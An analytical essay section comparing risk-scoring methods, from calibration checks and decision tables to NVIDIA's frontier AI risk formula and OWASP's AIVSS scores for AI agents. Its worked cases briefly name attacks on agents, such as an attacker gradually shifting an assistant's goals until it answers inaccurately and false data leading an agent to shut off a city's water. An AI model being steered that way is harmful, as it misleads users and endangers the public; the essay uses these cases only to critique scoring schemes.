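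A first guess at a probability may be poor, but giving it as a number lets people find out how poor. Suppose an assessor gives 50 unrelated hazards a 20 per cent chance each of happening this year, and 18 of them happen. If the estimates were right, the chance of 18 or more would be below 1 in 100, so the assessor is almost certainly guessing too low and can adjust. If the assessor had called all 50 "unlikely", nobody could say whether 18 was too many. Bands with stated limits allow a coarser check. If the hazards a department puts in the 5–25 per cent band keep happening 40 per cent of the time, the department has clearly misjudged them, but nobody can tell from the band whether an estimate was 6 per cent or 24.

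The same kind of check can also train assessors. An assessor gives a range for each of 20 quantities that somebody else can look up, aiming for 90% of the ranges to contain the true value. If only 11 of the 20 ranges contain it, they are too narrow, and the assessor can practise widening them. There is no equivalent exercise for a severity rating of "major".

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) applied checks like these to language models. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasons, and then revise. Lorenz and Fritz used models in place of the experts. Their main accuracy test used a single round in which five simulated experts estimated how often a given AI agent would succeed on a set of hacking or security tasks, given the success rates of other agents. The true rates were known. For the two leading models tested, the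 correlation between estimated and true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the test. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were much worse. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as proper confidence intervals, since they weren't meant to contain the true value a fixed percentage of the time. Even so, a client who assumed that the true value lay inside the range would often be wrong. Nobody could have discovered this from verbal answers such as "medium, with moderate confidence", because they can't be checked against a true value.

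Written reasons also helped. In a repeat of an earlier study on ransomware, the models' estimates for one question differed systematically from human experts' estimates. The models' explanations showed that the question was ambiguous, and the difference went away after Lorenz and Fritz reworded it. Two assessors who give a hazard a 2 and a 4 may also be interpreting the question differently, but they can't tell from a register that records only the ratings.

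Calculating with numerical estimates can also reveal inconsistencies between them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared simulated experts with human ones on a model of AI-assisted ransomware attacks. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 per cent away. The human estimates implied that the risk rises steadily as the AI can handle harder tasks, but the simulated ones implied that it sometimes falls. That makes little sense, and the analysts could see it only because they had calculated the risk from the estimates.

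Combining several people's judgements is also easier to justify with numbers. Suppose two assessors put the chance of hazard X at 0.1 per cent and 40 per cent, and both put hazard Y at 6 per cent. On the national register's scale, X gets ratings of 1 and 5, which average 3, and Y gets two 4s. Y therefore ranks higher, although the average chance for X is 20 per cent, more than three times as high. Averaging the logarithms of the chances would support the ranking, because it gives 2 per cent for X. A company can test both ways of averaging on past estimates to see which came closer to what happened. It would also be worth asking the assessors why their estimates for X differ by a factor of 400.

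Estimates are hardest to check for rare disasters, because even a long period without one is weak evidence of how likely it is. An organisation can do better by checking its estimates for the steps that lead to a disaster. A hospital may never have a fatal ward fire, but it will have small fires, blocked exits and alarms that fail their tests, and each year it can compare how often these occurred with its estimates.

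## Alternatives to multiplying ratings

Organisations can set priorities without multiplying ratings. The alternatives differ mainly in how much the assessor has to know. A lookup table needs only ratings in the right order. Logarithmic grids need bands with stated limits, scored warnings need probabilities, and simulations need a range for every factor. Methods that require more information remove more of the flaws but give the assessor more opportunities to make mistakes.

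### The action priority table

Suppliers to the car industry used to rank failures by RPN. Some had to prepare separate FMEAs for different customers, because American carmakers followed a manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and German carmakers followed one from their industry association, VDA. In 2019 AIAG and VDA published a joint handbook that replaced RPN ranking with a table. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) condenses that table into a single grid.

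Engineers still rate severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, but then they look up the combination and read off an "action priority". If it is high, the team must make an improvement or write down a strong reason for not making one. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, the team need not act. This is the part of the grid for the worst failures, those with severity 9 or 10:

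| Occurrence | Detection 1 | Detection 2–4 | Detection 5–6 | Detection 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | High | High | High | High |
| 6–7 | High | High | High | High |
| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The table removes the relabelling problem, since a team could call the ratings A to J and get the same priorities. It also separates the catastrophe and the inconvenience that tie at an RPN of 120, rating the catastrophe (10, 6, 2) high and the inconvenience (2, 6, 10) low. It gives most weight to severity, but less than Wheeler's three-digit code does. Wheeler's code ranks an 811 above a 799, while the table rates 811 low and 799 high.

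Barsalou generated 10,000 random sets of ratings to see whether the table would save work. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more, a threshold that some companies have used for taking action, while only 3,199 had a high action priority. A team acting only on high priorities would therefore have less to do, as Barsalou concludes, but raising the RPN threshold would also shorten the list. The better argument for the table is that it prioritizes different failures than an RPN threshold does. Of the 3,199 high priorities, 249 had RPNs below 100, and 625 of the low priorities had RPNs of 100 or more.

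The main drawback is that many items receive the same priority. Of the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings, 322 are high priority, 210 medium and 468 low. An FMEA can run to hundreds of lines, so a team might have a hundred high-priority items and no guidance on where to start.

The table also jumps from low to high, skipping medium, when the occurrence rating of a life-threatening, undetectable failure rises from 1 to 2. Low is correct if a 1 means that the failure cannot happen, as it does on some scales. But engineers can be wrong in judging a failure impossible, and here a one-point disagreement determines whether anyone has to act.

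### Decision trees for software flaws

A lookup table can also lead directly to a decision. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) proposes this for software flaws. Its system, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), has separate decision trees for organisations that write patches, organisations that install them and teams that coordinate between the two. Several of SSVC's designers, including Spring and Manion, also wrote the Carnegie Mellon critique of CVSS.

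An organisation deciding whether to install a patch works through four questions. Are attackers already using the flaw? How exposed is the affected system? How useful would the flaw be to an attacker? How badly could an attack harm people or the organisation's work? The answers lead to one of four outcomes:

- **Defer:** do nothing for now.
- **Scheduled:** fix the flaw during regular maintenance.
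- **Out-of-cycle:** fix it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- **Immediate:** put all resources into the fix, and stop normal operations if necessary.

A flaw that attackers are already using can never end in "defer", whatever the other answers are. If there is no sign of exploitation, the outcome is "defer" or "scheduled", or "out-of-cycle" if the possible harm is very high. Nobody has to choose numbers to produce these results. A complete tree typically has 30 to 100 combinations, so a security manager can read them all and change any that seem wrong. The manager can also see what a stopgap would achieve. A firewall rule might change a system's exposure from "open" to "controlled" and lower the priority while the rule is in place.

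Ties are deliberate in this system. If three flaws are all "scheduled", the organisation can patch them in whatever order is convenient. Spring and colleagues argue that the finer ranking in CVSS was mostly noise, because assessors' scores are off by 1.5 to 2.5 points and the "medium" band runs only from 4.0 to 6.9. This overstates the case. If no score were off by more than 1.5 points, a 5.3 and a 5.6 would be interchangeable, but a 6.9 would almost always belong above a 4.0.

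They also say that uncertainty blurs the boundary between CVSS bands but doesn't affect SSVC, because its outcomes have verbal definitions. They estimate that a flaw scored at 8.9 has about a 40 per cent chance of really being "critical", which starts at 9.0. But an analyst using a decision tree may also be uncertain, for example about whether attackers have started using a flaw, and a wrong answer can change the outcome. The CVSS survey found people split 60 to 40 on a question with two possible answers, so the questions in a decision tree also need to be tested for agreement. Spring and colleagues themselves call their trees hypotheses that need testing before anyone relies on them.

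Neither the car industry's table nor SSVC measures how much worse one problem is than another. If two "immediate" flaws need the same engineers, or a company is deciding whether to buy a £50,000 control, someone has to estimate how large the risks are.

### Grids with logarithmic axes

A further improvement is to give the bands numerical limits, with each band a fixed multiple of the one below. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends these logarithmic axes because they can separate hazards whose risks differ enormously. The curves of equal expected loss become straight diagonals because multiplying two numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms, which is also why assessors can add logarithmic codes. If both axes use tenfold bands, all the cells on one diagonal cover the same range of expected losses, so it makes sense to give them the same priority.

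A cell for chances of 1 to 10 per cent a year and losses of £100,000 to £1 million still covers a hundredfold range of expected losses, from £1,000 to £100,000 a year. Cells on the next diagonal up cover £10,000 to £1 million. The two diagonals overlap between £10,000 and £100,000, so a hazard on the lower diagonal can have a larger expected loss than one on the higher diagonal.

How often this happens depends on where the hazards fall on the grid. Suppose they are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a five-by-five grid where each band on both axes spans a tenfold range.

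| Position of two hazards | Share of pairs | Order given by the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Same diagonal | 14% | Tied |
| Neighbouring diagonals | 26% | Wrong in 1 case in 24 |
| Two or more diagonals apart | 61% | Always right |

The logarithmic grid puts only about 1 per cent of all pairs in the wrong order. It does far better than Cox's colouring of a five-by-five grid with equal bands, which guarantees the order of 16 per cent of pairs. Part of that advantage comes from using nine priority levels instead of three colours, though the effect is small. The logarithmic grid would do less well on a real risk register. If the register's common hazards are mild and its severe ones rare, most of them will sit on two or three diagonals in the middle of the grid, where the ties and overlaps are.

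The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published in July, is a current example. Its fivefold likelihood bands suit such a grid, but its impact axis is harder to use. In 2023 the Cabinet Office described that axis as logarithmic, but each risk's position on it came from combining scores for seven kinds of harm, from deaths to damaged international relations. The government's guide to the 2026 edition lists the five impact levels without giving their limits, so readers can't draw the diagonals from it.

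Many of the entries tie, and eight share one cell, including river flooding, heatwaves and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. The pandemic scenario shares another cell with the loss of drinking water. Both are rated "catastrophic", the top category, which has no upper limit. Logarithmic bands reduce range compression except at the open ends of the scale, where the worst hazards are.

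Averaging the codes can also mislead when risks are grouped, as it did with two assessors' estimates. In the 2023 edition, the Cabinet Office grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. A group of two risks with likelihood ratings of 1 and 5 would appear at 3, although the chance of at least one happening is above 25 per cent.

### Weather warnings that can be scored

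Stated limits alone allow only a coarse check on assessors' judgement. Taggart and Wilke designed their weather-warning matrix so that forecasters can score it afterwards. Their example is a warning for heavy rain in Sydney over 24 hours. The columns stand for rainfall above 100, 150 and 200 millimetres, and the rows for probabilities below 10 per cent, 10 to 40, 40 to 70, and 70 or above. The forecaster marks one cell in each column, and the most serious colour marked becomes the warning.

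Suppose the forecaster estimates a 66 per cent chance of more than 100 millimetres of rain, and a chance of between 10 and 40 per cent for each of the two higher levels. The first two cells are yellow, but the cell for more than 200 millimetres is orange, so the service issues an Orange Warning. An ordinary matrix allows only one mark per hazard, so the forecaster would have had to choose whether to plot the more likely rainfall or the more severe one.

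The columns overlap on purpose, so any day with more than 200 millimetres also counts as a day with more than 100. If the columns were separate bands (100 to 150, 150 to 200 and over 200), a forecast of 9 per cent for each band would produce no warning, because every figure is below 10 per cent, even though the total chance of more than 100 millimetres is 27 per cent. A forecast of 11 per cent for the lowest band and zero for the others would produce a Yellow Warning, although the total chance is only 11 per cent. Overlapping categories prevent this problem, which also arises in accident splitting.

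After the rain has fallen, the service checks each column against each of the three probability thresholds. If the forecaster put the chance at or above a threshold *p* and the rain stayed below the level, the penalty is *p*. If the forecaster put it below *p* and the rain exceeded the level, the penalty is 1 − *p*. In the example, 136 millimetres fell, which exceeded only the first column's level. The forecaster had put the chance below 70 per cent for that column, for a penalty of 0.3, and above 10 per cent for each of the other two, for a penalty of 0.1 each. The total is 0.5. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who had called all three levels unlikely would have scored 1.8.

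These penalties reward honesty. Let *q* be the forecaster's real estimate of the chance. On average, the two possible answers cost

"at least *p*": *p*(1 − *q*)

"below *p*": (1 − *p*)*q*

and the first is smaller exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. A forecaster who exaggerates to be safe, or plays a danger down to avoid a fuss, can therefore expect a worse score. By contrast, Taggart and Wilke say that a measure such as certainty times severity would not fit their instructions to forecasters, though they don't prove this formally.

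The service can set the thresholds by comparing how bad a missed flood is with how bad a false alarm is. In an imaginary river town, flooding above four metres closes the primary school, and residents consider a miss about three times as bad as a false alarm. The service should then warn when the probability of such a flood reaches 1/(1 + 3), or 25 per cent. For a six-metre flood that cuts off a third of the town, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 20 per cent. This method expresses the extra weight for severity as a ratio that people can debate, and the ratio has a meaning that the numbers in Hillson's scheme lack.

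It takes many days of forecasts to tell good forecasters apart. Taggart and Wilke simulated a million days, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who never warned averaged 0.418, and one with good information who followed the rules averaged 0.066. Another with the same information who warned too readily did only slightly worse, averaging 0.069. A hospital could score its forecasts of falls or infections, but fatal ward fires are too rare to score this way. People can use the method to decide when to warn about each hazard, but not which of two hazards to spend money on.

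Their case study of Tropical Cyclone Jasper shows why the forecaster needs probabilities. On 17 December 2023, a European forecasting centre's high-resolution weather model predicted 57 millimetres of rain for the Australian city of Cairns, far below the 298 millimetres at which warnings could begin. Used alone, it would have produced no warning. The centre also ran an ensemble of 51 forecasts, six of which exceeded 415 millimetres. After smoothing, the ensemble gave a 15 per cent chance of extreme rain and an Orange Warning. Cairns got 370 millimetres. This is only one storm, but the single best estimate left out the chance of extreme rain, which the city needed to know.

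### Ranges instead of ratings

Krisper wants organisations to replace ratings with ranges and carry them through the whole calculation. The usual procedure is Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random frequency and a random loss from the assessor's ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how large the expected loss might be and how uncertain that estimate is. The analyst can also use them to draw an exceedance curve.

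In a hypothetical example, a company is 90 per cent sure that an event happens between 0.01 and 0.1 times a year, and 90 per cent sure that its average cost is between £100,000 and £10 million. If both quantities are lognormal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and independent, the example can be worked out without a computer.

The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, is its median: 0.0316 events a year and £1 million. The product of the medians is £31,600 a year. The standard deviation of each logarithm is the logarithm of the ratio between the range's ends, divided by 3.29 (a 90 per cent range is 3.29 standard deviations wide):

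frequency: ln(10) ÷ 3.29 = 0.70

loss: ln(100) ÷ 3.29 = 1.40

If the factors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add, so the logarithm of the expected loss has a standard deviation of √(0.70² + 1.40²) = 1.57. The average of a lognormal quantity is its median times e raised to half the square of this standard deviation, which here is £31,600 × 3.4, or about £108,000. The 90 per cent range runs from £2,400 to £415,000.

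Multiplying the two middle estimates would give £31,600, less than a third of the average. Suppose a control costs £20,000 a year and would halve the risk. Judged by the £31,600 figure, it would seem to save only £15,800 a year and so not be worth buying, but on average it would save £54,000. The company can also use the calculation to decide what to investigate first. Four-fifths of the spread (1.40² out of 1.57²) comes from the loss estimate, so an afternoon with the company's insurers would probably help more than another meeting about frequency.

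Other assumptions leave the middle estimate alone but change the average a great deal:

| Assumption | Median | Average | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | £31,600 | £108,000 | £2,400–415,000 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms | £31,600 | £176,000 | £1,500–665,000 |
| Independent, but the loss could be £31,600 to £31.6 million | £31,600 | £366,000 | £830–1.2 million |

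A simulation can account for dependence between factors, which ratings don't show, but only if someone includes it. By default, a spreadsheet simulation draws every factor independently.

These figures describe uncertainty about the long-run average cost, not next year's cost. In about 96 years out of 100, the event won't happen and the cost will be zero. A company worried about bankruptcy also has to simulate individual years, with a separate range for how much the cost varies from one event to another. Larger models, such as those of AI-assisted cyberattacks, combine many more estimates.

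### The false-precision objection

Many practitioners distrust these quantitative methods because the inputs are often guesses. A simulation that returns £107,627 from two guesses looks far more certain than it is. Spring and colleagues say that numbers are more useful when data support them and people agree on how to measure, and they thought that the management of software flaws met neither condition in 2021.

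Scarce data are a reason to use wide ranges, and replacing a range with a category doesn't improve the guess. An assessor who rates the loss in the example as "major" is as uncertain as one who writes "£100,000 to £10 million", but the rating doesn't show that the loss could vary a hundredfold. Rounding the answer to "about £100,000, and possibly over £400,000" avoids implying more accuracy than the estimate has.

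The objection still holds for the width of the ranges, which can easily be too narrow, as the Delphi test with language models showed. In the table above, making the loss range ten times wider more than triples the average, although the middle estimate stays at £31,600. When there are hardly any data, the company can't tell from its records which range is right. It should then calculate the result with both ranges and see whether its decision changes. If it does, nobody knows yet whether the control is worth buying.

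More precision often doesn't change the decision, and then a coarse screen is good enough. Suppose again that a control would halve the danger and that the company judges by expected loss. At £400 a year, the control pays for itself even at the bottom of the widest range in the table, while at £1 million a year it is too expensive even at the top. Tenfold bands would settle either case, so Krisper goes too far in saying that quantitative methods are always preferable. More precise estimates are worth the extra work for prices in between.

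A screen is also suitable only when its mistakes can be caught before they do serious harm. A team that sorts hundreds of software flaws a week can use a decision tree and review the deferred ones when attackers' behaviour changes. A rare disaster marked "low" may go unreviewed for years because nothing happens to prompt another look. If a hazard falls in an open-ended top band, or scores "low" only because one of its ratings is 1, the company should record an estimated range before closing the file.

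## Multiplied scores for AI models and AI agents

The chipmaker NVIDIA and OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, have each published a scheme that turns short ratings of AI risks into a single number. NVIDIA's scheme covers the hazards of AI models, while OWASP's covers security flaws in AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using other software.

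### NVIDIA's score from 1 to 64

Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe a two-stage process. NVIDIA first rates a model's intended use, capabilities and autonomy on scales from 1 to 5, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the model's risk category. Object-recognition software might be a 1 in a shop but would be a 3 in a hospital. The category determines who must approve the product. A 4 needs approval from the head of a business unit, and a 5 needs approval from an independent committee. This stage involves no arithmetic, so renumbering the five levels in the same order would not change who must approve a product.

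In the second stage, engineers list the product's hazards and score each one:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

NVIDIA calls the first bracket severity and the second observability. The ratings are:

| Factor | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Very low probability 1, low 2, medium 3, high 4 |
| Duration | Transient 0.5, intermittent 1, permanent 2 |
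| Speed of onset | Gradual or cumulative 0.5, rapid 1, instantaneous 2 |
| Detectability | Easily detected 0.5, hard to detect 1, latent fault 2 |
| Predictability | Localised 0.5, uniform 1, random 2 |

A high observability rating means that a hazard is hard to observe, so the formula is close to the engineers' risk priority number, except that it splits severity and detection into two ratings each. Its scores also have similar gaps. The 324 possible combinations of ratings give only 36 different scores, with none between 48 and 64.

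The sample table from Simkin and colleagues, which is a template rather than a record of a real assessment, gives a disinformation hazard an initial score of 49. No combination of ratings produces that score, which may be a slip for 48. The table then lists three controls, which reduce the hazard's likelihood, slow its onset and make it easier to detect, and gives a remaining score of 5. Those controls can reduce 48 to 5 only if blocking toxic prompts lowers the frequency from "high" to "very low". They can't reduce 64 below 6.25.

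The spacing of the numbers is a more serious problem. The other four scales double at each step, while frequency rises evenly from 1 to 4, so a hazard with "high" frequency counts for only four times as much as one with "very low" frequency. NVIDIA gives no probability ranges for these levels. If "high" meant one chance in two and "very low" meant one in 10,000, the first hazard would be 5,000 times as likely as the second.

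The spacing between ratings can also reverse a ranking. Suppose hazard A has a frequency of 2, a severity of 4 and an observability of 3, for a score of 24. Hazard B has ratings of 4, 2 and 2.5, for a score of 20. If the frequency ratings doubled at each step like the others, running 0.5, 1, 2, 4, A would score 12 and B would still score 20.

### Severity without the size of the harm

The formula doesn't measure how many people a hazard harms or how badly. A model that instantly and permanently deletes one person's holiday photos gets the maximum severity, 2 + 2 = 4. A medical model whose small dosing errors slowly poison thousands of patients gets 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the other ratings are the same, the photo deletion's risk score is 60 per cent higher.

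Speed of onset is worth recording because a slow harm leaves time to intervene, but it can't replace a measure of the harm's size. "Localised" is a rating on the predictability scale, whose other end is "random", although the word might seem to refer to size.

The first stage partly makes up for this by putting healthcare in a higher category than retail. But the category isn't part of the formula, and every frontier model (one more capable than any that exists) goes into category 5 anyway. Simkin and colleagues list weapons of mass destruction and large-scale discrimination among the hazards such a model might pose. The category doesn't distinguish between these hazards, and the score has no term for the number of deaths.

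The formula can also favour the wrong control. Suppose a disinformation hazard scores 64. A hidden watermark that makes the output easy to detect lowers the score to 4 × 4 × 2.5 = 40. A filter that reduces the frequency from "high" to "medium" lowers it only to 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. The watermark gets the better score, although it doesn't stop anyone from producing disinformation and helps only if somebody checks for it. The filter might have blocked nine-tenths of the disinformation, since the scale doesn't define where "high" ends and "medium" begins.

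### The case for relative scores

Simkin and colleagues argue that people perceive risk differently, so "the exact quantity of each individual risk does not provide much insight". They consider it far more valuable to compare risks across models and types of harm, and they want a standard measure to help engineers make trade-offs.

Engineers can still use the score to compare a hazard before and after a control if the control lowers one rating and leaves the others unchanged. No rating has risen to offset the reduction, so they can trust the direction of the change.

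A relative ranking isn't enough to judge trade-offs. Suppose a filter lowers a model's disinformation score from 36 to 24 but raises its discrimination score from 9 to 18. To decide whether the 12-point drop outweighs the 9-point rise, engineers would have to know how much harm a point represents on each score. People may well disagree about how bad a privacy breach is compared with an injury, which is a good reason to record how many people each would affect and let decision-makers weigh the harms.

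### How graders judged NVIDIA's framework

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall grade was 18 per cent. Anthropic got the highest grade, 34 per cent, and NVIDIA got 16 per cent.

They call NVIDIA's formula sophisticated and give it 50 per cent for how it prioritises severe and probable risks. But they find no clear link between the formula and any step-by-step account of how a harm would come about, and they can't tell how assessors should arrive at the ratings. They therefore give NVIDIA zero for a precisely defined method of modelling risks, although their summary lists a "robust risk modeling methodology" among its strengths.

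The 50 per cent is not evidence that the multiplication works, because Stelling and colleagues say they checked whether each framework describes the required processes, not whether the processes are well designed. They point out that NVIDIA could easily set a limit that scores must stay below once controls are in place, but they would prefer one such as a stated chance of a stated number of deaths. They are right, because a hazard that is very improbable, permanent, instantaneous, easy to detect and uniform scores 1 × 4 × 1.5 = 6, and would pass a limit of 10 whether it killed one person or a million.

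The grades are weighted averages of ratings on a seven-step scale (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent), so they depend on how the graders spaced the steps. The gap between NVIDIA's 16 per cent and the median of 18 per cent is too small to mean much. The more useful finding is that no company in the study states the risk it will accept as a probability combined with an amount of harm.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

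OWASP starts from the idea that the same flaw can do more damage in an agent than in ordinary software. It gives the example of a flaw that lets attackers send their own commands to a database, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but could be catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

The resulting method is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Version 0.8 came out in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). An assessor first works out the flaw's base score under CVSS version 4, then rates the agent on ten factors, scoring each 0 if absent, 0.5 if partly present and 1 if fully present.

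| Factor | What earns a full rating of 1 |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on live or critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools, such as control of databases or cloud services |
| Language | Plans and uses tools directly from instructions in ordinary language |
| Context | Bases its decisions on broad signals from its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | Behaves very variably, with weak guardrails |
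| Opacity | Leaves no way to trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Keeps its memory from one session to the next |
| Identity | Takes on different roles or permissions as it runs |
| Multi-agent | Works with other agents in complex arrangements |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write or run code |

If *B* is the base score and *F* is the sum of the ten ratings, the formula is

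uplift = (10 − *B*) × (*F* ÷ 10) × *T*

score = (*B* + uplift) × *M*

*T*, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. The default is 0.97, because many attacks on agents are written in ordinary language and AI systems can quickly turn a demonstration into a working attack. *M*, the mitigation factor, is 1 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection, and 0.67 for strong protection.

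In one of OWASP's ten worked cases, an attacker gradually shifts the goals of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The base score is 2.1, or "low", and the factors add up to 6.5. With no protection, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1, or "high".

### How little the flaw can matter

Setting *M* to 1 and writing *k* for (*F* ÷ 10) × *T* turns the formula into

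score = (1 − *k*) × *B* + *k* × 10

so the score is a weighted average of the flaw's base score and 10. The more capable the agent, the more weight the 10 gets. With a factor sum of 9 and the default threat multiplier, *k* is 0.873, and each point of base score adds only 0.127 to the result. A base score of 2 becomes 9.0 and a base score of 9 becomes 9.9. Both are "critical", which starts at 9.0. Even a base score of zero, which CVSS gives to a flaw with no impact, would become 8.7.

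When the uplift is much larger than the base score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, because patching the flaw alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". In the assistant's case, lowering the base score from 2.1 to zero would only reduce the score from 7.1 to 6.3. But the score stays that high because the formula adds the uplift instead of multiplying by it. An attacker can't exploit a flaw that no longer exists, however powerful the agent is. The advice may still be good, because fixes for agents are often incomplete and a restricted agent would also do less damage if another flaw were exploited.

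### A warning about averages

OWASP is unusually open about the limits of its scores. It warns that the difference in harm between a 5 and a 6 isn't the same as between a 9 and a 10. It tells assessors, "Do not average scores across findings," and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical.

The formula breaks this rule when it combines its own inputs. *F* ÷ 10 is an average of ten ordinal ratings, and the score is a weighted average of a CVSS score and 10. The warning is about averaging finished scores, but the reason for it applies equally to the ratings. Nothing shows that "partial" self-modification is half as dangerous as "full", or that it matters as much as partial memory.

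In the worked cases, this affects the bands as well as the decimals. The table shows three of them recalculated with other values for "partial" that keep the three levels in the same order.

| Case | Partial = 0.25 | Partial = 0.5 (official) | Partial = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider corrupts an agent's memory | 8.5, high | 8.9, high | 9.2, critical |
| False data makes an agent shut off a city's water | 8.9, high | 9.2, critical | 9.4, critical |
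| Attacker shifts an assistant's goals | 6.9, medium | 7.1, high | 7.3, high |

The other seven cases stay in the same band, mostly because they score well above 9.0. When "partial" has its official value of 0.5, the water shutdown falls in a higher band than the corrupted memory and so counts as more urgent. When the value is 0.25 or 0.75, the two share a band.

### Counting the same ability more than once

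An agent that writes and runs its own code on live servers without asking anyone gets a full point each for autonomy, tools and self-modification. If its other factors add up to 3 and the flaw has a base score of 5, the result is 7.9, or "high". Treating the three as one ability worth a single point would give 6.9, or "medium".

The three abilities can vary independently. An agent might have powerful tools but need permission each time it uses them, so it makes sense to record autonomy and tools separately. Adding them is harder to justify, because each matters mainly in combination with the other. An agent that can control live systems unsupervised gets two points for those abilities, the same as a chatbot gets for a long memory and reasoning that nobody can trace. OWASP describes an agent's abilities as a "force multiplier", but the formula adds them with equal weights.

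Some abilities also count in the base score. CVSS version 4 includes ratings for harm to other systems, and OWASP tells assessors to base these on everything the agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents. The same tools and links then add points in the list of ten. In the worked case on misused tools, an agent's connection to a company's development systems raises the base score, and its tools and links to other agents also get full ratings in the list. The double counting has little effect in that case because the base score is already 9.4 and the uplift can add only part of the remaining 0.6. This limit is sensible, but it reduces the effect of double counting less when the base score is low or middling.

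It is also sometimes unclear what the factors are rating. In another case, a criminal uses a deepfake to extort money from a chief executive. The case gets full points for tools, because the agent generates voice and video, and for opacity, because the deception is designed to go unnoticed. Both scores describe the criminal's agent, which the company can't restrict.

The assistant whose goals shift gets a full point for self-modification because it updates its own goals. But the scoring guide reserves the full point for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write or run code, and gives half a point to agents that can only update their prompts or settings. With half a point, the case would score 6.7 instead of 7.1 and drop from "high" to "medium". OWASP considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because it crosses a boundary. When the base score is this low, a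 half-point disagreement on one of the ten factors can produce a gap almost that large.

### The ceiling on protected systems

Strong protection multiplies the score by 0.67, so no system with strong protection can score above 6.7, which is "medium". Partial protection limits the score to 8.3, which is "high". For a highly capable agent, the protection rating largely determines the band. With a factor sum of 9 and the default threat multiplier, the results are:

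| Protection | Base score of 2 | Base score of 9 | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak or none | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Partial | 7.5 | 8.2 | High |
| Strong | 6.0 | 6.6 | Medium |

OWASP chose 0.67 because it doubts that any protection can remove all the risk from systems as unpredictable as agents. It calls the number provisional and plans to adjust it using data from real deployments. The reasoning supports a lower limit on the factor, but the same number also caps the score. Strong protection would reduce the water-shutdown case from 9.2 to 6.1, below the unprotected assistant's 7.1. That order might be right if the protection almost never fails, but the formula doesn't account for how often it fails. Protection that stops 90 per cent of attacks lets through 100 times as many as protection that stops 99.9 per cent, and an assessor could call either one strong.

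A company that uses the scores to decide which agents need a thorough review should therefore also look at each agent's score before protection. OWASP recommends that a committee combine the scores with its judgement when it classifies an agent. The committee could then notice that an agent rated "medium" controls a water supply.

### Bands and a draft decision table

The advice to compare bands instead of decimals is good, and few scoring schemes give it so plainly. But the uplift makes the bands less useful for telling risks apart. By base score, three of the ten worked cases are critical, three are high, three are medium and one is low. After the uplift, seven are critical and three are high. Comparing bands separates 36 of the 45 possible pairs before the uplift and only 21 after it. High scores are expected, because these are meant to be among the most serious risks to agents, but a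 security team still has to decide which of the seven critical ones to deal with first.

OWASP is also working on decision trees of the SSVC type and intends people to use them alongside the scores. A draft table in CERT/CC's *AIVSS* has three questions:

- **Exploitation:** is there no known exploit, a public demonstration, or an active attack?
- **Agent:** is it a closely supervised "copilot", a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" with broad autonomy?
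- **Impact:** would the damage be contained, significant, or critical, meaning a threat to public safety or the whole organisation?

Of the 27 combinations, one leads to "defer", seven to "scheduled", 11 to "out-of-cycle" and eight to "immediate", which are the four usual SSVC outcomes. A worse answer to any question never lowers the priority. There are no numbers to relabel, and the third question covers the size of the harm, which NVIDIA's formula leaves out.

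The table also separates the worked cases more clearly. If the water-treatment agent is a prime mover and its failure would threaten public safety, the outcome is "immediate" even if nobody has shown how to attack it. If the assistant is a copilot that can do only contained damage and the attack method is public, the outcome is "scheduled".

The draft reduces the double counting by putting autonomy, tools and self-modification into a single question, but critical infrastructure can still count twice, because interacting with it is part of the definition of a prime mover and a threat to it makes the impact critical. The table also has no separate question about protection, but a company can still lower an agent's priority by restricting what it can do. If the water-treatment agent needed human approval for its actions and could no longer run code, it might count as a copilot. With no active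 attack, the outcome would then fall from "immediate" to "out-of-cycle", and the company would still have to fix the flaw before its next regular maintenance.

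## Likelihood and severity bands in AI risk surveys, standards and models

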